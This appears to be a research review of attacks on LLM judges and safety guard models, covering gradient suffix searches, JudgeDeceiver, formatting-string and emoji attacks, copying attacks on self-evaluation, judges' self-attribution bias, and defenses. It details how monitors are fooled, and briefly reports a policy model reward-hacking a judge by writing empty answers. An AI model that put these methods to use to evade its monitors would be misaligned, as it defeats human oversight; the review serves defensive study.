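Perplexity is the usual measure of unnatural wording. A text has a perplexity of 10 if predicting each token is, on average, as hard for a language model as choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Strings of random symbols can have perplexities in the millions, so a simple filter could reject them. The penalty helps an attacker avoid such a filter.

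For a toy example, take a judge that computes its score the way Shieldstral does, and let m be the gap z_yes − z_no, where "yes" means harmful. The score is then

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If the gap m is 3.0 for a harmful text, the score is 0.95 and the judge flags it. An addition that lowers m by 3.5 brings it to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, so the text passes a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would stop this attempt, but reducing m by about another 0.35 would let the text pass again.

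### Gradients, scores and verdicts

An attacker with a copy of the judge's weights can use gradients to estimate, for each position in the added text, how much swapping in each token in the vocabulary would help. These estimates are rough, so the program runs the judge on a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to jailbreak chat models.

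An attacker without the weights has to run the judge on every candidate. Scores help because they show gains too small to change the verdict. In the toy example, an addition that shifts the gap by 1.0 lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.88, and the verdict stays the same. An attacker who sees only verdicts can recover some of this information by testing each candidate on many texts and counting how many pass.

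Trying each of 10,000 words on 40 texts, and doing this four times to build a four-word phrase, takes 1.6 million runs of the judge. That may be practical on the attacker's own computer, but a commercial service would probably notice. Attackers can therefore search on a surrogate, a different model that they control, and hope that the result also works on the real judge. They can also search a smaller space. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes a program that attacks judges of quality by making style edits that don't change the meaning. The program learns which edits to try next using only the scores that the judge returns.

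Automated search doesn't always find attacks much better than handwritten ones. Maloyan and Namiot also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful candidates. Its highest success rate was 73.8%, against Gemma 3 4B as a quality judge, according to Al Masoud and colleagues. That was 6 points above the best handwritten attack on the same judge, a gap within the margin of error.

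### Phrases that work on many texts

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise a judge's score for almost any text. Their program tries each word in an English word list, keeps the one that raises the average score most, then looks for a word to follow it. They ran it on FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model that rated summaries and chatbot replies from 1 to 5. GCG worked less well than this simpler search.

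Four added words raised the average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 on summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 on replies. This was enough to put nearly any text at the top of its group. The phrases had much less effect when the judge had to choose the better of two texts, raising the attacked text's chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparisons are harder to attack because a phrase has to work whatever the other text is.

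They then tried the phrases on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They write in the abstract that transferred phrases can produce top scores whatever the text, but the detailed results are mixed. The phrases transferred well when judges rated how naturally a reply continued a conversation, less well when the more capable models rated overall quality, and inconsistently when judges rated summaries. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases than to longer ones, possibly because the later words exploited quirks of the surrogate model.

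Some of these judges were poor even without an attack. Mistral 7B's scores for overall summary quality had a correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings, compared with 0.53 for GPT-3.5. Such a poor judge may be easy to manipulate, so the results could overstate the danger to a competent one.

Raina and colleagues could partly detect the phrases by their high perplexity, with F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.82. But half of the test texts contained a phrase, so a detector that flagged every text would have scored 0.67, only slightly below the lowest of these scores.

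The difference between the two formats is the most relevant finding for safety screening, because a safety judge usually gives an absolute verdict on one text, as the more vulnerable judges did. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because text that raises a quality score may not reverse a safety verdict.

### Text tailored to one question

JudgeDeceiver is a gradient attack on judges that pick the best of several responses. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, assume that the attacker knows the question and the judge's prompt but not the competing responses. The attacker therefore has another model write stand-ins for the competitors, and searches for text that makes the judge prefer the attacker's response to them. The program minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

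L = αL_answer + βL_option + λL_perplexity

- L_answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge writes a particular sentence naming the attacker's response as the best.
- L_option is the same quantity for just the token that identifies that response, such as "B".
- L_perplexity is the perplexity of the added text.

The program sums the losses from placing the attacked response at each position in the list, because many judges favor responses in certain positions.

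In the paper's first version, the attack succeeded 88–93% of the time on two 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B. Plain GCG succeeded about 30–40% of the time, and a handwritten sentence of praise about 10–20%. Al Masoud and colleagues give 89–99% for JudgeDeceiver, which probably comes from the revised paper.

Shi and colleagues also removed each loss in turn, using one question and Mistral-7B. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% without L_answer and to 84% without L_option, but rose to 98% without L_perplexity. So in this small test, making the text more natural lowered the success rate by only one percentage point. They later tested two defenses based on perplexity and found both insufficient.

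A year later, Maloyan and colleagues measured far lower rates. Besides the handwritten appeals described earlier, they used GCG to build two attacks on judges that choose between answers A and B. Their comparative attack maximizes P(B) − P(A) directly. Their justification attack raises P(B) too, but also makes words of praise more likely and words of criticism less likely in the judge's explanation. They tested both attacks against JudgeDeceiver and two controls:

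| What they added to answer B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the comparative attack | 31.2% | 32.4% |
| Text from JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Text from the justification attack | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Successful attack text with its tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The shuffled text shows that the attack depends on the order of the tokens, not just on which tokens it contains. The justification attack may have done worse because its search had to change many words in the explanation as well as the verdict.

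JudgeDeceiver succeeded about 90% of the time in one study and 23% in the other, most likely because the two studies ran different attacks under the same name. Shi and colleagues ran a separate search for each question, using the judge's gradients. Maloyan and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver as a set of universal templates that need neither access to the judge's parameters nor a new search for each case. If they tested it that way, they removed the attack's main advantage.

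The two studies also used different questions. Shi and colleagues picked 20 by hand and used a lot of computation on each, while Maloyan and colleagues took theirs from a public collection of human judgments about chatbot answers. The judges came from different model families, and the newer ones were smaller.

The studies agree better on plain gradient search. The comparative attack is essentially GCG with a simple objective, and its 31–32% success rate is close to the 30–40% that Shi and colleagues measured for GCG. Even that rate may be too high, because Maloyan and colleagues always attacked answer B and didn't test the attack with the answers swapped. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, GCG's success rate fell from 38% to 8.6% when they counted only cases where the judge chose the attacked response in both positions. JudgeDeceiver still succeeded 79–87% of the time by this stricter measure.

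All these results are for judgments of quality. An attacker could use the same program against a safety judge by replacing "B" with "safe", and for a guard model that returns a single word, L_answer and L_option would be nearly the same. But we can infer little about safety verdicts from these success rates, because safety verdicts are usually more clear-cut.

### Formatting symbols and the 99% claim

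Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said in *Auditing the Gatekeepers* (2026) that its AdvJudge-Zero tool had bypassed judges 99% of the time using innocent-looking text such as list markers, headings and role labels. The post presents these judges as security gatekeepers and describes an attacker getting toxic content approved. Unit 42 also said that retraining judges on the strings the tool found can reduce the success rate to near zero.

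The accompanying paper, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), tests how judges assess correctness, not safety. Each judge receives a question, a response and a reference answer, and classifies the response as correct or incorrect. The questions are mostly mathematical, and the paper states that the experiments don't attempt to bypass safety filters.

The search program gives the judge's model a question, collects short strings to which the model assigns a high probability at the start of a solution, and inserts each one into the full grading prompt. It keeps the strings that change the verdict from "no" to "yes" and ranks them by how many questions they work on and how far they move the gap between the two answers. The search needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients. Unit 42's statement that the tool interacts with a model "strictly as a user would" is therefore misleading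 for services that return only text.

The model assigns the strings high probability, so their perplexities are about 1 to 100, compared with a million or more for typical gradient attacks. A perplexity filter would be unlikely to catch them.

The very high success rates depend on two features of the test. The string replaced the entire response, so the judge approved responses that contained no answer. An attack also counted as successful if any string in a large pool worked, and the pool for one judge and dataset contained 936 strings. The median success rate for a single string was 30%. If ten such strings worked independently, at least one would succeed 97% of the time.

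Li, Wu and Liu also ran a more realistic test in which they kept the wrong answer and added the string after it. The sets of strings weren't always the same in the two tests, but the contrast is large:

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, a specialized grader | 49–100% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69–100% | 27.5% |
| Qwen and Gemma chat models | 79–100% | 23% or less |
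| Two specialized graders built on Qwen2.5-7B | 2–11% | 0% |

Replacing the response makes no sense in an attack on a safety judge, because once the attacker deletes the harmful text, the judge is right to clear what remains. The last column is the closer comparison, although there too the judge was checking correctness, not safety. Two of the specialized judges resisted all the added strings, although Unit 42's post implies that every specialized judge was vulnerable.

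The strings seem to work for different reasons on different judges. Li, Wu and Liu tested strings found on other families of models, again using them to replace the whole answer. When they removed every string that contained a special symbol, a role label, a reference to the answer or a word that stated a verdict, the success rate on Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Omni-Judge was mostly vulnerable to text that imitates the structure of a prompt, which software could strip out. On Qwen3-30B, the same filter reduced the success rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words worked too. A single casual word of agreement got 50–87% of wrong responses accepted.

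The retraining claim is better supported. Training the judges on the discovered strings cut the attack success rate from 99.1% to zero on Omni-Judge and from 99.4% to 3.7% on Qwen3-30B, matching the figures in Unit 42's post. On strings discovered using other model families, Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, but Omni-Judge's rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%. Omni-Judge's rate on those strings fell to 10% only when the researchers gave each type of string equal weight in training. A developer who tests only on the strings used for retraining could therefore badly overestimate the improvement.

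Search can also happen without an attacker. Li, Wu and Liu trained a small model to solve math problems, using Qwen3-30B's verdicts as the reward. In five of ten training runs, the model began collecting rewards for wrong answers, mostly by writing nothing, which the judge approved. With the retrained judge, this happened in none of the ten runs. A developer who used a safety judge as a reward might face a similar problem, because training would favor any response that the judge wrongly clears.

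### Split words and emojis

*Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2024) tested safety verdicts. The attack changes how the judge divides words into tokens. A space in the middle of a harmful word splits it into two fragments whose embeddings differ from that of the original word. An emoji in the same place also splits the word, and it adds a meaning of its own.

Search plays a small part here. For each word, a program tries every possible position and picks the one where an insertion changes the word's embedding the most. It uses a small separate model for this and never consults the judge. Wei and colleagues tested the insertions on 1,432 harmful responses. These are the percentages that six of the judges flagged:

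| Judge | Unchanged | Words split by spaces | Emojis at random positions | Emojis at chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3 | 64.6 | 39.0 | 35.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1 | 72.4 | 55.9 | 51.3 |
| ShieldLM | 78.4 | 40.0 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| WildGuard | 93.2 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3 | 78.9 | 84.3 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

On the four guard models, splitting words lowered the average detection rate from 83% to 60%, and random emojis lowered it to 41%. Choosing the positions lowered it only another 5 points. Among the chat-model judges, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude hardly changed, and GPT-3.5 flagged many more responses than before. Wei and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may have seen similar texts in training.

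Wei and colleagues also tested attacks in which an ordinary generator adds the misleading text itself. They added an example with emojis to jailbreak prompts, and GPT-3.5 copied the style in its responses. Across 552 prompts and ten judges, the average share of responses flagged fell from 62% to 50%. ShieldLM's share fell the most, from 58% to 25%, while DeepSeek's rose by about a point. Eiras and colleagues later described this route to the judge, through an ordinary generator, as unstudied.

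This shows that the route can work, but the 12-point fall doesn't cleanly measure how well emojis fool judges. GPT-3.5 wrote new responses when the prompt asked for emojis, and these may have been less harmful than the originals. Wei and colleagues also counted a jailbreak as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrase, so some responses the judges cleared may have been harmless.

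The choice of emoji also affected the commercial judges. Innocent-looking emojis usually lowered detection, and hostile ones usually raised it. These judges were probably using the emoji as evidence about the text, which is a different effect from failing to recognize a split word. A test that restored the normal spelling but left the emojis beside the words would help separate the two effects, but Wei and colleagues don't report one.

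They also used GCG to find a suffix that made Llama Guard clear harmful responses, and had the generator add it to its output. Gao has since run a gradient attack on the HarmBench classifier, and other researchers have looked for suffixes that work on a generator and its judge together. Wei and colleagues tested their suffix on three other guards as well, using responses from a jailbreak that disguises requests as code. The percentages flagged were:

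| Guard model | No addition | Emojis | Suffix found on Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 23.4 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 41.5 | 31.2 | 48.0 |
| ShieldLM | 38.5 | 18.5 | 90.7 |
| WildGuard | 47.8 | 32.2 | 61.8 |

The suffix worked better than the emojis on Llama Guard, but the other guards flagged more responses with the suffix than with no addition. This suggests that an attacker should search on a copy of the guard in use. However, Wei and colleagues tried only one suffix, and the generator again wrote new responses each time, so the result doesn't prove that gradient attacks never transfer between guards.

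## Experiments in which one model writes the response and judges it

The easiest judge to add to a chatbot is a second copy of the chatbot's model. Phute and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They had each model write 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, then pasted each response into a new prompt and asked a model whether the response was harmful. When the question came after the response, each model flagged 98% of its own harmful responses. GPT-3.5 flagged none of its harmless responses, while Llama 2 flagged 9% of its harmless responses, and 42% when the question came first.

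A model can recognize harm it has just written because it judges the response without the jailbreak that produced it. Some of the jailbreaks worked by making the generator start with an agreement, which a model then tends to continue. The copy that acts as judge only has to answer a question about the response, not continue it.

None of the responses contained text addressed to the judge. Phute and colleagues tried to reproduce GCG, the gradient search for jailbreak suffixes, but their search never converged. They also hand-picked Llama 2's harmful responses for explicit harm. The 98% therefore measures how well these models recognize blatant harm when the attacker ignores the judge.

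### What independence hides

A system that screens responses fails when the generator produces something harmful and the judge clears it:

P(system fails) = P(generator fails) × P(judge misses | generator failed)

The bar means "given that". Developers rarely know the last term, and replacing it with the judge's false negative rate on a test set can understate how often the system fails. Suppose the generator fails on 20% of attacks and the judge misses 10% of the harmful texts in its test set. Multiplying these gives a 2% failure rate for the system. If the judge misses 28% of the harmful responses that this generator produces under attack, the true rate is 5.6%, nearly three times as high.

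For two defenses that face the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express the gap as a correlation. If the defenses fail with probabilities a and b, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, this again comes to 5.6%. Independence is the special case ρ = 0.

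Failures of the two defenses can be correlated because some requests are easier to attack than others, even if the defenses don't share a flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, and attacked each one separately. Failures of the six safeguards other than the guard model were strongly correlated. But successes in two runs of the same attack on Vicuna without a safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Adjusting for how easily each request could be jailbroken removed 71% of the association among the six safeguards.

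The judge's miss rate also depends on the attack. The guard model cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%. Using a thirtieth of the search budget, a different attack, in which a model kept rewriting its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard.

### One attack on both copies

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested attackers who address the judge. They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and let the judge read the request, the response or both. As a baseline, they attacked only the generator, using suffixes found with GCG, and succeeded against Vicuna 95% of the time. When a second copy of Vicuna judged the responses, none of these attacks succeeded.

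Part of the judges' success may have come from detecting the suffixes rather than the harm. When Brown and colleagues added a trained suffix to harmless requests, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged every one, and GPT-4 flagged 68%. This doubt applies only when the judge reads the request.

The researchers then attacked the generator and judge together in two ways. In a direct attack, they added a suffix to the request that was meant to affect both models. They built it by joining two separately found suffixes, by improving one suffix for each model in turn, or by searching for a single suffix using a weighted sum of the two objectives. In a copying attack, they instructed the generator to answer and then append a suffix aimed at the judge. Wei and colleagues also attacked through an ordinary generator in this way, using emojis.

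The table shows the results when the same model writes and judges the response. The direct attack is the one that used the weighted sum. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, which gives P(judge misses | generator failed).

| Model and attack | What the judge read | Attempts that beat the generator | Attempts that beat both | Share of the generator's failures the judge missed |
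|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, direct | Request | 81% | 57% | 70% |
| Vicuna, direct | Request and response | 43% | 21% | 49% |
| Vicuna, copying | Response | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Vicuna, copying | Request and response | 80% | 21% | 26% |
| Llama 2, copying | Response | 23% | 21% | 91% |
| Llama 2, copying | Request and response | 48% | 6% | 13% |

When Vicuna judged only the response, the copying attack succeeded on 67% of requests against the generator alone and on the same 67% against the generator and judge together, so the judge stopped none of the successful attacks. In the baseline test, the same judge had missed none of the generator's failures. A developer who assumed that the judge's misses were independent of the generator's failures would have multiplied 67% by zero and expected no attacks to succeed against the pair. The baseline miss rate was useless for predicting the result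 because the new responses contained text written to make the judge miss failures.

The judge did much better when it saw the request as well as the response. The attack beat the generator on 80% of requests but beat the generator and judge together on only 21%, so the judge stopped about three-quarters of the generator's failures. The request probably helped because it stated the harmful goal in plain words and included the suffix aimed at the generator, which Vicuna tends to flag anyway. Faulty copying can't explain the improvement, since Vicuna followed the copying instruction 97% of the time in this test and 82% of the time when the judge read only the response.

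There are two reasons not to read these figures too precisely. Brown and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained no standard words of refusal, the same loose test that Wei and colleagues used. They also found only one suffix for each judge and described the copying attack as "quite finicky".

### The case for self-evaluation

Brown and colleagues still recommend self-evaluation. They argue that the generator and judge together did better than the generator alone, even in the worst case, because an attack aimed at both models works less well on each. Vicuna's own failure rate dropped from 95% to 67% when the prompt also had to make it copy text meant for the judge, so adding the judge made the system safer even though the judge stopped nothing.

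That benefit depends on the attacker's skill, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. It also didn't always appear with Llama 2. When the judge could see the request, the copying attack succeeded against the Llama 2 generator 48% of the time, compared with 45% for the attack on the generator alone.

The researchers' other argument rests on a test with GPT-4 as the judge. They gave it requests and responses containing suffixes found for Vicuna, using three versions of the direct attack. The three versions got past the Vicuna generator on 57%, 30% and 43% of requests. They got past both the generator and the judge on 1%, 1% and 10% when GPT-4 was the judge, compared with 49%, 2% and 21% when Vicuna judged itself. GPT-4 resisted text meant for another judge, but the experiment doesn't show how it would fare against text found by searching on GPT-4 itself, which would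 require access the researchers didn't have.

### A second copy that checks the request

In *SELFDEFEND*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model begin answering the user's request while a second copy checked the request. The checker either quoted the harmful part of the request or stated what the user actually wanted, and the system released the answer only if the checker found nothing wrong. The average success rate of the jailbreaks they tried fell to 5% with GPT-4 in both roles and to 24% with GPT-3.5 in both.

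In *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, an early version of the project, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warned that someone who knew about the checker might use prompt injection against it. For the later tests, Wang and colleagues trained two checkers from Llama 2 on GPT-4's outputs, one to quote the harmful part and one to state the intention. These checkers are no longer exact copies of the generator, but they share a base model with Llama 2 7B, one of the chatbots they protect.

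Wang and colleagues attacked that chatbot and each checker with separate GCG text in the same request. Set beside their results for GCG on each checker alone, the outcome is a good test of independence:

| Checker | GCG beat the checker alone | GCG beat the chatbot | Expected to beat both if independent | Actually beat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the harmful part | 8% | 43% | 3% | 32% |
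| States the intention | 9% | 47% | 4% | 4% |

The independence assumption is almost exactly right for one checker but off by a factor of nine for the other. Both checkers use the shared base model, so it can't explain the difference. Having to put the user's intention into words may make a checker harder to fool. Alternatively, the text aimed at the chatbot may have happened to help against the quoting checker. The figures come from separate searches, so chance could account for some of the gap, but two other automated attacks also got past the quoting checker more often (15% and 11%) than the other checker (2% and 1%).

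The paper also includes the test that Phute and colleagues couldn't run, a direct attack on the LLM Self Defense filter. GCG succeeded 99% of the time, and an attack that learns by trial and error succeeded 82% of the time. Against Llama Guard, the same attacks succeeded 100% and 74% of the time. A judge that catches nearly all blatant harm evidently offers little protection once someone searches for text to fool it, but the training that Wang and colleagues gave their checkers helped a great deal.

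To test prompt injection, Wang and colleagues used an automated method that can see the checker's answers and searches for distracting text to place after a harmful request. It fooled the quoting checker on 21% of 100 requests and the other checker on 17%. They call these rates low, but one success in five or six is useful to an attacker with many harmful requests to choose from. The test didn't measure whether the chatbot would then have answered.

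### Leniency toward one's own work

None of these attacks requires the judge to favor its own writing. A judge may miss harm because it is vulnerable to the same text as the generator, or because it is lenient toward anything it wrote, even when there is no attacker. An experimenter can test for a shared vulnerability by giving the same text to different judges, and for leniency by giving one judge the same text while changing only who appears to have written it.

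Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran the second kind of experiment on ten models. They asked the models to rate an action, such as a change to a program or an email that leaks a document. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, or in the model's own earlier turn, after which the user asked for a rating as a follow-up. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn.

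The effect was largest on mistakes. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the code in a follow-up, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one response. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 code with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented the code as Claude's own. So the text's place in the conversation matters most when the model actually wrote the text. A developer who tests a judge on stored examples from other models could miss the problem.

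In one setting, self-attribution made a judge five times as likely to approve insecure code that the generator had written after following a prompt injection. The injection targeted the generator and contained no instructions for the judge. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help. Simply telling the model that it had written the code usually changed its scores by less than half a point out of ten.

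The remedy for this bias is to start a new conversation for the judge. Phute et al. and Brown et al. both did this, so self-attribution probably contributed little to their results. But a new conversation doesn't protect the judge from a suffix inside the response, as Vicuna's 67 failures out of 67 show.

Other studies of favoritism disagree, partly because they test different things. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the model names on cybersecurity plans and found no average change in the judges' scores. This resembles the weak effect of stated authorship on ratings of code. But in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o favored the option linked to itself in all 12 tests of job candidates, security products and medical chatbots, and Gemini did so in 8. A name may affect the rating more when the judge sees only a short description of a product than when it can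 read the whole plan or program.

*CAREBench* (2026) analyzed 7,489 judgments about child safety. Judges were modestly less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each generator behaved. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found no such bias in mental health conversations, but its test would detect only a fairly strong one, because it compared how often GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model agreed in their verdicts on different generators.

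Phute and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. Llama 2 wrongly flagged 9% of its own harmless responses but 38% of GPT-3.5's. It may have been less likely to flag text in its own style, or GPT-3.5's responses may have been harder to classify.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Language models make many of the same mistakes whoever builds them, so a judge from another company may still share blind spots with the model that wrote the response. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Pairs from the same company agreed slightly more often. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after adjusting for company.

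A judge's own mistakes can look like favoritism. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that more capable judges lost the most accuracy when their own answer was wrong. They may have favored their own answers, or they may still have been mistaken about the question.

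Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors on safety data. Judges chose between two responses in 300 pairs with known preferred answers. The study converts n judges with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
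|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Six leading and five small models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models from different companies shared more of their errors than three models from Google did. On these safety pairs, a majority vote among the three leading models was no better than their average member. The mixed group of eleven had the best majority vote, but with only 300 pairs, a lead of two or three points could be chance. On a separate set of pairs about general quality, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.07 between leading and small models. Difference in ability seems to matter more than difference in maker, but Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify the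 cause.

Even a different type of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), chat-model judges repeated nearly all the high-confidence errors of Jev, the commercial judge that writes no text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared a model's own safety decisions with outside judges' verdicts on its replies. The model agreed with the outside judges about as well as they agreed with one another. So it didn't stand out as a poor judge of itself, although agreement doesn't show that any of the judges is right.

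### Does a different judge stop injected text?

Those comparisons all concern ordinary mistakes. There is less evidence on text meant to mislead a judge, and most of it comes from judgments of quality. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to write instructions that led other models to produce responses Cohere's Command R+ would score highly. Three judges not used in the training also gave those responses the highest scores. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, bare orders that had worked on open judges succeeded on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 28.7% of the time, close to the 31.1% success rate of bare orders overall against those two judges. An order in plain words is not tailored to any judge, so changing the judge helps only if the new one is better at ignoring orders.

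Maloyan and Namiot also report that bare orders succeeded only 12.4% of the time against a committee of seven mixed models that decided by majority. That figure is hard to accept because the average success rate against a single judge was 46.3%. If seven such judges failed independently, a majority would still fail about 42% of the time. The paper also names only five models, although the committee had seven.

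Attack text found by search is more specific to the judge it was found on, so using a different model as the judge has a clearer advantage here. GPT-4 resisted suffixes found for Vicuna, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' result that a suffix found on Llama Guard made other guards flag more often. The advantage lasts only while the attacker doesn't know which judge the system uses or can't search on it. HiddenLayer's warning about a product that uses one model type in both roles is most relevant to these attacks, because an attacker who has found text that works on the generator's model doesn't need to search on a second model.

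Using a different model as the judge is also not enough if that model is weak. In the three direct attacks against which GPT-4 did well, OpenAI's moderation service stopped none of the attempts that had beaten the Vicuna generator. Llama Guard 2 missed 28 of Vicuna's 44 failures (64%) when Brown and colleagues used the copying attack on it, with a suffix found for that guard and both the request and response visible. Vicuna missed 26% when judging its own responses under the same kind of attack.

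## Controlled tests of defenses

A developer can try to protect a judge by changing its prompt, retraining it, changing how the software obtains a verdict, or limiting what the judge reads. Each has a drawback, usually false alarms or lost context.

### Warnings, markers and escaping

The simplest defense is a sentence in the policy telling the judge to disregard any instructions in the screened text. Kanwat added one to Shieldstral's policy, and forged tasks worked as well as before. This makes sense if Shieldstral is grading the decoy rather than obeying instructions.

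Kanwat expected changes to the format to do better, since the attack depends on imitating the developer's labels. Escaping the brackets around the attacker's labels, so that they no longer matched the developer's, left the bypass rate at 88%. Stripping the labels left it at 91%, and surrounding the screened text with a random marker that the attacker couldn't guess left it at 93%. Shieldstral accepts labels in many styles, so it may accept escaped labels too. The result for stripping is harder to explain because the same words without labels had produced no bypasses in an earlier test. The stripping probably left enough of the structure for the guard to recognize.

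An attacker can't forge the fence, but it still fails because nothing in the guard's training gives it a meaning. Kanwat also tried a stricter version, wrapping the screened text in two reserved tokens that no typed text can produce. Without further training, 76.8% of attacks got past the guard, compared with 75.0% with no boundary.

Defenses of this kind also did little to protect judges that rate quality. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li and colleagues compared eight defenses on judges that score translations. Without a defense, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time.

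| Defense | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around the response | 61% | 93% |
| Repeating the task after the response | 64% | 92% |
| A warning in the prompt | 62% | 93% |
| Structured fields, with reserved markers filtered out | 60% | 84% |
| Rejecting text with high perplexity | 28% | 43% |
| The same check on short passages | 22% | 40% |
| Asking another model to detect attacks | 27% | 67% |
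| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 17% | 30% |

For the three detection methods, the last column is the share of honest responses that they accepted. For the others, it is how closely the judge's scores on honest responses matched its usual scores. The defenses that stopped most attacks also interfered most with the judging of honest responses. Perplexity filters, for example, rejected more than half of the honest responses. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised the score at all beyond what better content could explain, so these rates overstate the threat to a judge with only two verdicts. They also didn't test attackers who knew about the defense.

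In the same study, rewriting the judge's whole prompt had larger but less predictable effects. Li and colleagues tuned a standard prompt one component at a time, testing it on OpenChat-3.5 against a single handwritten attack. The new prompt reduced Mistral-7B's failure rate under that attack from 96% to 14%. But it raised OpenChat-3.5's average failure rate across three attacks from 2.1% to 6.1%. The content-only grading prompt that helped GPT-4o-mini ignore refusals might also help another judge less.

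Jev separates its questions more firmly from the text under review by taking them in their own field of the request. An attacker can write only in the text, and so can't edit the questions but can still affect the answers. In their comparison of Jev with chat-model judges, Li and colleagues ran an adaptive search against Jev. The search succeeded on 5 of 50 harmful requests, compared with 11 of 50 on GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. On phishing emails, it succeeded on 6 or 7 of 50, compared with 13 to 20.

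### Software that looks for forged structure

If the guard can't distinguish forged labels from real ones, ordinary software could check for labels before the text reaches the guard. Kanwat built a detector that flags any text containing a chat-format marker or a label from a fixed English list and passes all other text to Shieldstral.

The detector stopped every attack of the kinds used to develop the defenses, but it missed 23.2% of attacks of new kinds, which also used new decoys and questions. All the missed attacks had labels in Spanish or Chinese, which weren't on Kanwat's list. A longer list would catch them, so the 23.2% mainly measures how well the list anticipated the new attacks. An attacker who knows the list can look for a label that isn't on it.

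False alarms are a more lasting problem because harmless text has labels too. Kanwat tested 500 harmless texts laid out like forms, chat logs, question-and-answer lists and similar documents. Shieldstral alone flagged 5.8% of them, but the guard with the detector flagged 58.6%, so a company that screens support tickets or code could hardly use the combination.

A less strict version uses the labels only to split the text. The guard scores each piece and the whole text, and the software keeps the highest score. This flagged only 9.8% of the harmless structured texts but missed about as many attacks as the stricter version (23.4%), because it used the same list of labels. It also needs an extra run of the guard for every piece.

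### Training the guard on the most harmful part

Kanwat's main defense teaches the guard to behave as if it had made those cuts. During training, the developer generates the attacks and so knows exactly where the request ends and the decoy begins. The guard learns to give the whole text the score

t(c) = max(f(c), f(s₁), …, f(sₙ))

Here c is the whole text, s₁ to sₙ are its parts, and f is the score from a frozen copy of the original guard. Kanwat calls this segment-max training. Once trained, the guard reads the text in a single pass, and no software has to find the parts.

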